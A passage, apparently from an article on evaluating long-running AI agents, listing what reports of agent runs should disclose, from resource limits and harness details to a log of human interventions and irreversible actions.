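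- every limit on time, tokens, messages or money, how many runs hit each limit, and how they counted those runs
- the length in several units, such as elapsed hours, steps and tokens, and whether the token count includes text that the model reread
- how many agents worked at once, and the longest stretch that any one of them worked without a new context
- the exact model, its reasoning effort and the version of the harness, including how it compacts old text, what notes it keeps and what triggers a restart
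- which tests or other checks the agent could use during the run, and who judged the final result
- every human intervention, with its time and content, from a changed instruction or a repaired file to a hint about strategy
- any action that nobody could undo, such as a payment to a fraudulent supplier

The log of interventions is probably the item that readers most often lack. An engineer supervising an 11-day port could record each correction in just a line or two. Readers could then see whether the agent usually needed help every 20 minutes or every two days, which they can't tell from the 11-day total.
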